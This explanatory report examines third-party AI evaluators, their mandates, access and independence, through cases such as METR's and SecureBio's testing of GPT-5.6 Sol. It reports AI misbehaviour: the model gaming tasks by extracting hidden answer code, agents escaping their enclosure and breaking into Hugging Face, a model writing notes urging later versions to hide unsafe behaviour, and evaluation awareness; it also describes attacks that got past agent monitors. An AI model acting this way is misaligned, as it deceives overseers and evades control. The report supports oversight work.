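# Third-party AI evaluators: their mandates, their independence and their effect on developers' safety practice

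## Who evaluates AI developers from outside, and how an assessment runs

Third-party AI evaluators are organisations outside an AI company that test its models, check its safety claims or examine how it manages risk. They assess developers, the companies that train and run the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A developer might ask an evaluator to test whether a new model can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon, or whether the company's own monitoring would catch a model that misbehaves. Most evaluators are small nonprofits, but some are commercial firms, and several governments run their own institutes. Their work concerns what developers call safety practice, which covers the testing, safeguards, monitoring, release decisions and incident handling a company uses to limit harm from its models.

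### Parties and terms

Inspection trades classify assessments by who carries them out. A carmaker that tests its brakes on its own track makes a first-party assessment. A taxi company that tests the same car before buying fifty of them makes a second-party assessment, because it is a customer with a stake in the deal. An inspector who neither makes, sells nor buys the car makes a third-party assessment. Third-party inspection is old. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). The association became the first TÜV, and TÜV inspection now extends to vehicles and medical devices.

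Writers on AI often use terms such as "evaluation" and "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation behind it. A magazine that measures a car's stopping distance is evaluating the car. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, as when a laboratory tests a carmaker's advertised fuel consumption. An audit is a structured check of claims or practices against a stated standard, with access to evidence the public cannot see, as when accountants compare a company's ledgers and bank records with the accounting rules. Certification is a formal statement that a thing meets a standard, like the sticker a car receives when it passes inspection. Accreditation is an outside body's formal recognition that an organisation meets a standard. It can apply to inspectors, such as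 a car-testing station, or to the organisations they inspect, such as a hospital.

AI evaluations are common, but audits, accreditation and certification are scarce. Brundage and colleagues, who want audits to become routine, judged that no developer had undergone a full audit, as they define it, by the end of 2025, though they counted one review of an Anthropic risk report among the first at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. They also propose an accreditation programme for auditors. The British government's AI Security Institute wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too young for an evaluator to certify a system as safe.

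### The organisations

The best-known nonprofit is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed it in 2022. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and accepts free use of the companies' models but no money from them. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests what models know and can do in biology. Apollo Research is known for testing whether models deceive the people who run them. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. The forum's members wrote AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' access, independence and openness.

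Vals AI is a startup that builds tests of how well models do industry-specific tasks. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, now has staff embedded at Anthropic as evaluators.

Governments entered the field in 2023. The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models so that ministers and officials know what they can do. It can draw on national security information that a nonprofit would never see. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. Both countries belong to a ten-member network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, whose members include Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. The network describes itself as an effort to build internationally recognised ways of measuring advanced AI (NAAIMES, 2026). Government and commercial evaluators sometimes overlap.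 In February 2025 the US institute authorised Scale AI, a company that mainly sells training data, to test models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*.

### One engagement, from agreement to summary

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations. METR and SecureBio had both tested the model beforehand and published accounts of their testing, so the case shows an ordinary engagement in unusual detail.

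An assessment begins with the developer choosing the evaluators and the timing. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading developers, says its members bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce a useful result. When OpenAI described its plans for a later model, Astra, it promised testing by government agencies and by "select AI safety organizations" that it would choose itself. The parties then sign a contract. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. METR doesn't charge for such work, while SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, discloses this publicly, and refuses any payment that depends on the result.

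From then on, evaluators work in secrecy, because an unreleased model is a commercial secret and its release date often is too. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's model is being tested, and they refer to it by a code name. The AI Security Institute gives one code name to each company and another to each test.

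The developer also decides what the evaluator may see. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails or trained refusals. It also provided the model's raw chain of thought (the working notes a model writes before it answers), a guide to running the model as a coding agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire about the company's internal practices. METR used the model through an API, which lets a program send questions and receive answers, so the model stayed on OpenAI's computers. For SecureBio, OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous biology questions. This is more access than most evaluators get, since Brundage and colleagues found that the majority have the same access as any member of the public. It still falls short of what the AI Security Institute considers necessary, which includes being able to fine-tune the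 model, or retrain it on a specific task, to bring out abilities that ordinary questioning misses.

Outside evaluators usually have little time to test a model. SecureBio (2026) had access to OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April. A policy head at Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. For Astra, OpenAI agreed to five business days, but SecureBio, which had already narrowed its plans, received four.

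Within those limits the evaluator chooses the method. SecureBio took OpenAI's suggestions on how to get the best performance out of GPT-5.6 Sol but kept control of the test design. The UK institute prepares for short access periods by writing and approving its experiments and drafting the eventual report before it connects to the model. The first tier of its plan is automated testing, which takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A surprising result leads to one or two weeks of work with more human effort. A serious result leads to several weeks of work with outside experts, sometimes including trials of whether people do a task better with the model than without it. Evaluators also keep some test material secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model on them. SecureBio holds back a private set of tasks, shares no solutions and reports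 only summary scores.

METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests or using forbidden shortcuts, and METR detected this more often than in any public model it had run on the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400.

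METR did not consider any of these numbers robust, but it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. It based this conclusion partly on the long-run trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) had firmer measurements. The model beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of four tests of biological knowledge, and every human expert on all four. The railfree version usually found a known, if inconvenient, way to get a genetic sequence past a commercial program used to catch dangerous DNA orders, while the version meant for release refused that task. SecureBio examined the safeguards only after the limited release, and found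 that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk questions, against more than 90% for the best models on that test. Results at that stage can still affect a wider launch, but these came too late for the decision of 26 June.

That decision belonged to OpenAI. Evaluators report what they find, ideally before the launch, and the developer decides whether to release, delay or add safeguards.

The final step is publication, where the two evaluators worked under different rules. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's text. METR understood informally that they would look only for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions and softened no wording at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. Under its own published rules, SecureBio shows a report to the developer before publication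 so that the company can mark business secrets for removal. The developer may not remove a result because it is unflattering, and SecureBio tells readers if a cut materially affects the conclusions. Many evaluators publish nothing themselves. The only public record of their work may be a line in the system card, the document a developer issues with a new model, and Brundage and colleagues found system cards that did not name the evaluators.

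### From GPT-4 to embedded teams

METR dates its first model evaluation, of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, to 17 March 2023. Its staff then worked as ARC Evals, a project of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, which became independent that December and took the name METR. The post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* described the early tests as informal pilots and said the companies had made no formal commitment to give METR access. Governments made the first formal arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, and that November the US institute and its British counterpart published their first joint evaluation, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

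By September 2026, METR had listed fifteen model evaluations, twelve of them done in partnership with the developer. It did the other three alone, all on the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. Before release, outsiders can access a closed model only if its owner permits it.

From late 2025 the work widened beyond single models. In October 2025 METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the danger of sabotage by its own models. In March 2026 it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic, trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's AI agents. A joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI followed in May, based on the most capable models those companies were using internally. Its main finding, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents at these companies plausibly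 had the means and motive to start running unsupervised on a small scale, but could not have hidden a large operation from an active investigation.

The shift came because a model can do damage inside the company long before customers get it. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). This happened in the summer, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their enclosure and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to investigate. In September Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the control of AI systems, published what they had found in three weeks of attacks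 on OpenAI's internal monitoring.

### The size of the sector

Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR in September 2026 that there were a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. They are small. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, as CNBC (2026) reported, and Vals AI grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. SecureBio's AI team tripled in size in 2025, according to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026).

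Outside evaluators have begun to raise money quickly. In October 2024 METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million, METR's share of a $38 million grant to a joint project with the research institute RAND. Contributions to METR for the whole of that year came to $13.6 million. In August 2026 METR announced that donors had committed around $71 million in the previous six months, more than five times the 2024 total, though the money may arrive over years. The same month, Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round from investors.

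CNBC reports that the leading developers have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people. METR's $71 million is less than one per cent of even $10 billion. Some tests are also expensive. One tester told Axios that to check whether a model could exploit unknown software flaws, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising, and the developers are competing for the same people.

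In its GPT-5.6 Sol summary, METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight that the public can rely on. Neither METR nor SecureBio could have stopped that release or ordered OpenAI to strengthen a safeguard. Developers still invite evaluators in and publish more about the results than they did in 2023, but a company could do both without changing how it builds or releases its models.

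## What evaluators are asked to do: supply evidence, check claims or improve practice

An evaluator's mandate is the task it takes on, and the terms of that mandate determine what the evaluator examines and who learns the findings. When METR and SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, METR judged the model against a danger threshold in OpenAI's own rules, while SecureBio measured its knowledge of biology and its refusals. OpenAI could also have hired someone to strengthen the refusals and retest them a month later.

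### The parts of a mandate

A mandate has six parts: a question, an object, a standard, an audience, the evaluator's duties after a finding, and a duration.

The wording of a question can bias the answer. *Why Neutrality Matters In Workplace Assessments*, a consultant's article on Mondaq, describes clients who wanted an assessor to "validate employee concerns", which presumes that the concerns are sound. The consultant prefers "determine if", because an assessment may also contradict what the client believed. A developer that asks an evaluator to confirm that its safeguards work also presumes the answer, in this case one that favours the developer.

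The object of an evaluation is the thing examined, such as a model, a safeguard or a company's handling of incidents. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) want evaluators to define it precisely by stating which version of a system they examined, for which uses, and what they left out. An updated version would need a new examination. A finding about a model's use in drafting emails would not apply when an employer uses the same model to screen job applicants. Brundage and colleagues worry instead that an evaluator will examine one component and mistake it for the whole, so they want audits to cover a company's software, computing hardware and decision-making.

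An evaluator's standard may be a law, a test score, an industry norm or the company's own policy, and some evaluators work without one. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, observed that assessment against a defined standard is good at prompting specific action, such as a required repair or a bar on sale (CDT, 2025). Investigating a particular harm without a fixed standard can reveal that the established approaches are themselves inadequate.

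Evaluators may report to the public, a regulator, a board of directors or the developer's engineers. Under a November 2026 agreement, for example, the research company Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Evaluators' duties after a finding vary just as widely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists four possible arrangements for handling a serious concern: no set procedure, a report to a senior employee responsible for safety, a report to an oversight body such as the board, or a report to the government.

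The length of an evaluation limits how thorough it can be. METR and Redwood Research had six days on site at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and they could not question the model involved. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators in place continuously, partly so they can test whether a fix still works.

These parts combine into three roles. In a facilitating role, an evaluator supplies tests, expertise or evidence so that others can judge and decide. In a verification role, it checks whether a claim is true or a company meets a standard. In an improvement role, it tries to improve safety practice by recommending changes and following up on them.

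| Part of the mandate | Facilitating role | Verification role | Improvement role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What can this model or safeguard do? | Is this claim true? Does the company meet this standard? | What should change, and has it changed? |
| Object | Usually one model or safeguard | Whatever the claim covers | The whole practice, including staff and procedures |
| Standard | Often none | A written claim, policy or rule | Good practice, as the evaluator judges it |
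| Audience | Whoever makes the decision, often the developer | People who cannot see the evidence | The developer's managers and engineers first |
| Duties after a finding | Report it | State whether the claim holds | Recommend, return, escalate |
| Duration | Days or weeks | One review, or one a year | Continuous, or repeated visits |

### Where existing mandates fall

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) sorts the outside assessments its members use into three functions: supplementation, confirmation and robustness. In supplementation, outsiders help the developer with its own testing. For example, a developer with too few biologists brings some in to design tests for its internal team.

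Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment, and the Forum describes several ways to do it. An assessor can rerun the developer's tests, usually those with surprising results or scores close to a danger threshold. Reruns catch mistakes in execution, although a model's answers vary between runs. An assessor can also review the tests' design, for example to see whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. Such a review misses errors in how the developer ran the tests. An assessor can also trace the whole argument from the test results to the conclusion that a model is safe to release, looking for weak steps such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. This relies on documents, which describe how safeguards should work and may not match how they actually work.

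In a robustness assessment, outsiders choose their own methods to test the developer's conclusions, and may attack the model's safeguards. This falls between facilitating and verification, because the assessor brings new evidence but uses it to test a claim the developer has made. The Forum does not give assessors an improvement role. It wants them to make recommendations that developers can act on, but it describes no duty for anyone to follow these up, and it holds that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal processes.

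The AI Security Institute has claimed two roles at once. It said the benefits of independent evaluation include both verifying companies' claims and improving their systems, with the evaluator as a "constructive partner". In its modest example of partnership, the institute tells a developer which attacks got past the safeguards, and the developer strengthens those safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), propose a very broad verification role. Their auditor would check a company's safety claims and measure its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. The auditor would set its own criteria instead of accepting the company's, and would include recommendations in its report. They acknowledge that such an audit needs meaningful standards, and the Forum found in 2025 that the industry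 had no technical standards for testing the abilities of advanced models.

Until there are standards, evaluators can check a company against its own policy. By May 2025, twelve companies had published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an outsider check whether each company follows its own framework. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati technology company, had already committed to such reviews. The reviewer could apply the framework as written, turn it into a list of specific controls and check each one, or grade how mature each process is. In the lightest version, an accounting firm would look at published policies and organisation charts, and the company would announce that a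 review had taken place, without delaying any of its activities. In the most thorough, accountants and technical experts would interview staff and examine code and monitoring systems every year, and the company would hold back certain activities until it complied in key areas. Mowshowitz pointed out that none of the four outside groups OpenAI signed up in November 2026 has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own commitments.

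Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance with a framework from its adequacy, meaning whether it would limit the danger even if the company followed it fully. The two can differ widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the frameworks themselves, gave OpenAI's 25% on having outsiders replicate its tests. OpenAI had committed to using outside evaluators only if it judged that a release needed deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". A compliance reviewer could hardly fault the company on this, because a promise that loose is almost impossible to break.

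### Generating facts and analysing evidence

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, in notes on third-party risk assessment, instead separates generating facts from analysing evidence. An evaluator generates a fact when it runs a test and records that a model completed a task. It analyses evidence when it works out what existing facts, many of them from the developer, imply about risk. He classes METR's tests of dangerous capabilities as generating facts, its review of Anthropic's sabotage report as analysing evidence, and its joint assessment of four companies as both. He finds it odd that writers on auditing, including Brundage and colleagues, treat the two as one job, since they probably call for different skills.

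Facilitators mostly produce facts, compliance reviewers mostly analyse evidence, and evaluators with an improvement role need to do both. Shlegeris expects outsiders to produce only a small share of the facts that matter and companies to report the rest. If he is right, a verifier's conclusion will depend heavily on the company's honesty, so the verifier should trace at least some of the reported facts back to the original records.

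Shlegeris makes several other distinctions that bear on how to draw up a mandate. An evaluator may report on present risk, which can look trivial until shortly before it becomes severe, or on whether a company is preparing for later risk, which requires contestable assumptions about the future. It must also decide how to treat missing evidence. If it makes its best guess about a company that discloses nothing, a company with something to hide gains by hiding it. If it lowers the company's score, insiders who know more may dismiss the score, as some Google DeepMind staff did after the website AI Lab Watch rated Google poorly on security for lack of disclosure. Shlegeris also thinks that scores that let readers compare companies help put pressure on them but make them less willing to share private information.

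### One weak monitor, three reports

Suppose a developer has begun using a new, unreleased model internally as an agent that writes code and runs experiments, in 10,000 sessions a week. A smaller model monitors the sessions and flags any that look harmful, and human reviewers read the flags. In its safety framework, the company promises to monitor every agent session and to review serious flags within 24 hours.

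The system is weaker than the managers believe. Two research teams use a newer tool that isn't connected to the monitor, so the monitor receives only 7,000 of the 10,000 sessions. It flags 60% of the harmful sessions it receives, and reviewers reach 40% of serious flags within a day. If harm is equally likely in every session, and every flag on a harmful session counts as serious, then out of 100 harmful sessions 70 reach the monitor, 42 are flagged and about 17 are reviewed by a person within a day.

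The company might ask an evaluator in a facilitating role to measure how well the monitor recognises harm. The evaluator would write 200 realistic examples, feed them directly to the monitor and report that it flagged 120. This would be useful new information for the company. But because the test starts at the monitor, it would not cover the 3,000 sessions a week that never reach it, or the slow reviews. The company would also have to decide for itself whether 60% was good enough.

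An evaluator in a verification role would check the two promises. It would compare the full list of agent sessions with the monitor's records, look up when reviewers opened each flag, and report that the company had kept neither promise. It would not mention the 60% flagging rate, because the company never promised a rate. It would not propose a repair either. The company could comply by connecting the tool and hiring reviewers, or by rewriting its framework to promise less.

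An evaluator in an improvement role would follow a session from the agent to the human reviewer and find all three faults. It might recommend that the company connect the newer tool before more teams adopt it, improve the monitor using the kinds of session it missed, and put a reviewer on call at weekends. Six weeks later it would test again with new examples. If coverage had risen to 95%, flagging to 80% and timely review to 90%, about 68 of every 100 harmful sessions would now get a human review within a day. But outsiders would have no independent verdict, because the figure of 68 would come from the people who had designed the repairs. The public would not learn that the company had broken its promises, and the company alone would decide whether 32 misses in 100 were too many to keep using the model.

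### The argument for a narrow mandate

The argument for keeping evaluators out of repairs is that their value lies in their credibility. On this view, an evaluator that advises on a fix loses credibility because it gains a stake in the fix, which biases its later findings.

Credibility matters most when the evidence is private. Readers of the verification report cannot inspect the session records, so they have to trust the evaluator. Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", which he does not mean as a criticism, because the evaluator turns private facts into a public conclusion. The company can read the facilitator's 200 examples and run them again, so an evaluator with no reputation could be just as useful there if its examples were good. The premise is therefore much stronger for verification than for facilitation. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that credibility is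 also threatened when opponents portray evaluators as lobbying for policies that bring them work. He suggests that evaluators operate more strictly as businesses selling technical services, while government institutes and civil society groups decide where to use them.

An evaluator's stake in the outcome grows gradually as its advice goes further. Any engineer will take even a finding such as "The monitor does not receive sessions from this tool" as a recommendation. The Forum expects reviews of test design to end in specific suggestions, such as extra scenarios to close a gap, and does not suggest that this compromises the reviewer. The stake becomes serious when the evaluator picks one design over another, because it would then be partly responsible for a later failure. Until then, it can state what is wrong and what result would count as a repair without having much to defend.

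A narrow mandate also doesn't remove an evaluator's other stakes in the result, which may be larger. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, tells a satirical story about Andy, who leaves the AI company he founded with his sister to become an evaluator. While he is assessing the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary. He fears that anything less than a glowing report will lose him the job and any future invitation to evaluate, so he writes a favourable one. He would face the same temptation under a narrower mandate. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, cannot deal with the incentive to protect future access, and that its employment check misses pending job offers. Commercial ties raise the same problem. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, according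 to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

There is too little experience with AI evaluation to know how much a stake in a repair biases later findings, but in accounting, legislators considered the danger serious enough to limit the consulting that auditors may do for the companies they audit. In the invented case, an evaluator who had advised on the monitor would have some reason to choose easy examples for the retest. An evaluator whose advice the company rejected, on the other hand, has a reason to be harsh about whatever it did instead. Judging whether the monitoring is "adequate" leaves much more room for bias than counting the sessions that reached the monitor.

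Kalkar and colleagues defend a narrow mandate on separate grounds. They want an evaluator's findings to be "evidence, not verdicts", for regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to act on. Their evaluators would not choose which risks deserve regulation or decide what follows from a bad result. Other bodies would write the standards, license the evaluators and pay them, so that no single institution made the rules, applied them and checked its own work. The scheme depends on those other bodies, and the paper acknowledges that many of them do not yet exist or have no such task. Where they are missing, an evaluator that only supplies evidence may be supplying it to the developer alone.

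### The argument for a broad mandate

Supporters of a broad mandate argue that outside evaluation is meant to make practice safer. They say that developers fall short because they lack knowledge as well as will, and that evaluators, who have some of that knowledge, should share it and see that developers use it.

Safer practice is one of several aims of third-party evaluation. *Audit Cards* (2025) lists three purposes of audits: identifying risks, encouraging more responsive development and involving more people in deployment. The AI Security Institute also exists to inform the government, and Brundage and colleagues want audits to give investors and insurers grounds for confidence, though they accept that this aim and safety sometimes require different audit designs. Not every evaluator has to pursue safer practice directly. Patricia Paskov of AVERI told NPR that evaluations can inform a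 cycle in which developers test, fix and test again before deciding on a release, and an evaluator can contribute to that cycle just by testing. Homewood and colleagues cite research that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and add that staff may tell a reviewer about problems they have not shared with senior management.

A developer that lacked only the will to act might respond to exposure alone, so the remedy depends on whether developers also lack knowledge. Brundage and colleagues think internal testing suffers from a lack of both, and there is good evidence that developers lack knowledge. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic initially failed to detect cyber incidents that arose during its own testing. The company also reviews its training environments for any that might reward a model for seeking power, but it has not measured how well that review works,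 and some bad environments got through. METR's researcher at Anthropic found that the company's software could mislabel some agent activity and leave it largely unmonitored, a flaw METR called "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the infrastructure. In these cases the company did not know that something was wrong. Its own engineers are usually well placed to fix a fault once someone has pointed it out, so the evidence supports a mandate to find faults more than one to design repairs.

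Evaluators' knowledge is useful but uneven. Brundage and colleagues argue that those who work with several developers can spot a common weakness or pass a good safeguard from one company to another. A specialist in biology or hacking may also know things that nobody at the developer does. But the Forum found few experts who combined deep knowledge of a field with skill at drawing out what a model can do, and METR has trouble hiring. An evaluator can also show that a monitor missed 80 of 200 examples without knowing how to build one that would catch them. Charnock and colleagues think that judging whether today's methods of controlling model behaviour will work on more capable models would take expertise comparable to that of the developer's senior researchers. Measurements are unreliable too, and Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies evaluation, told NPR that results get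 less accurate as evaluators move from single models to systems of several agents.

The argument also assumes that developers act on advice. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in development decisions. Charnock and colleagues propose procedures to give the findings more weight. The developer would make a senior employee accountable for its response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board. The developer would also publish a plan for the recommendations it meant to adopt and report its progress. The evaluator would list in its quarterly report the recommendations that remained open, but would not need to design the fixes itself.

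### Who answers for the result

A broad mandate could let a developer shift responsibility to its evaluator. After an accident, the company with the weak monitor could point out that an outside expert had recommended the repairs and retested them. A narrow mandate carries a similar danger. Miranda Bogen, in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, described how people cite red-teaming and auditing as proof that they are dealing with risk, and warned of "checkbox exercises that provide false confidence". Homewood and colleagues likewise count a false sense of security among the risks of compliance reviews. If the company connected the missing tool and hired enough reviewers, it would earn a clean compliance report while its monitor still missed 40% of harmful sessions. In either case, it helps to have a named employee accept or refuse each recommendation in writing, so that the company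 is clearly responsible for the decision.

An evaluator can also give different roles to different people, as METR does at Anthropic. Even the METR researchers who work with the company on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Shlegeris sees little benefit in having one organisation both test a company's security and make the overall assessment. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, asks each developer to take in several evaluation organisations and let them say publicly where their conclusions differ.

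A wall between teams in one organisation stops them sharing information, but they still have the same director, funders and reputation. If METR's advisers recommended a monitor and METR's embedded team then found it useless, the failure would embarrass both teams. The wall also weakens the case for giving advice, since evaluators who cannot tell colleagues what they saw will find it harder to spread good practice between companies. Using two organisations avoids the shared embarrassment, although there are only a few dozen in the world and not all of them could do this work. In the invented case, one organisation would recommend the repairs and leave, and another would write its own examples and measure whether 17 had become 68. The developer would then have to vet and brief a second set of outsiders, which could take longer than the repairs.

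## What embedded evaluators may see and publish

An evaluator can draw conclusions only from the evidence it gets, most of which the developer controls. At the invented company with the weak monitor, an outsider who could only send questions to the model would not have learned that 3,000 agent sessions a week bypassed the monitor. An embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside the developer with access approaching an employee's, could have found the gap by comparing two lists. In the autumn of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders this kind of access, and then agreed very different terms with them.

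### What each kind of access can show

Proposals for standard access levels classify access to the model as black-box, grey-box or white-box, and each higher level also gives the evaluator more information about how the developer built and tested the model. A black-box evaluator sends the model questions and reads the answers. Grey-box and white-box evaluators get access to some or all of the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues list logits (the scores a model gives each possible next word), activations (the signals inside the model as it works), the ability to fine-tune the model, and weights (the numbers that make up the model).

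One clear success with black-box queries is enough to show that a released model can do something dangerous. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the developer's filters may have blocked the answer, or the evaluator may have asked badly. SecureBio tested a railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which ruled out the filters as an explanation, so it could learn more about the model's knowledge of biology than a paying customer could.

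Even a skilled evaluator misses a good deal by testing only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model can do damage inside the company before release. Many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and change its behaviour.

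Reading a model's raw chain of thought helps evaluators detect evaluation awareness. They may catch the model reasoning that a task looks like a test, or deciding to take the expected answer from hidden source code. A chain of thought that shows no such reasoning is weaker evidence, since it is reassuring only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence, including that the developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

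Training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, show where a behaviour came from. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began writing notes telling later versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user, according to OpenAI findings summarised in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An outsider who tested only the final model and saw no such behaviour could not tell whether further training had removed the habit or taught the model to conceal it. An evaluator with a series of checkpoints and the record of what the developer rewarded has some chance of finding out. The alignment work proposed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* includes the question of whether training may suppress evidence of worse misbehaviour.

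Checkpoints reveal little about how a company behaves, so evaluators need internal records for that. METR got some of this access when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025. Anthropic wrote the argument and METR criticised it, having seen a small amount of text that would be left out of the public version. According to METR (2025), the evidence included test results, a pilot alignment audit, the observed behaviour of models already in use, and information about safeguards. METR had also measured some of the same models in earlier work. It could judge whether the argument followed from the evidence and whether the planned cuts to the public version were reasonable, but it was poorly placed to identify what Anthropic had left out of the case altogether.

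Access to the running systems closes some of that gap. Changing one environment variable, a setting that a program reads from its surroundings, could trigger the mislabelling that METR's researcher found at Anthropic in March 2026. Anthropic could have built a copy of its monitoring system for outsiders to test remotely, but Charnock and colleagues point out that they would struggle to verify that it matched the original, which changes constantly.

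Interviews with staff are mainly useful for learning which records to ask for. In the invented company, an evaluator would find the missing sessions fastest if an engineer mentioned that her team had switched to a newer tool. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made the same point in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026): "They help you find your blind spots." But the engineer may be mistaken or have a grievance, so the evaluator needs the records as well.

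Evaluators need time to use all of this access. METR and Redwood Research first had two days on site at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They asked how OpenAI had put together the datasets it gave them, and requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first proved limited. Because there was so much material, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was simply wrong. This kind of analysis can support a finding that something happened, because a person can check the transcript, but it is much weaker evidence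 that nothing else happened.

### How much confidence an audit earns

The AI Assurance Levels rate how far outsiders can rely on an audit. They come from AVERI, which launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues describe the four levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, as ranging from "time-bounded system audits to continuous, deception-resilient verification".

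An AAL-1 audit can establish that specific claims about a system held up at the time, on the evidence the auditor saw, but not that they still hold after the next update. The auditor also depends on the developer for much of that evidence, so a developer that withheld its most damaging records might well pass.

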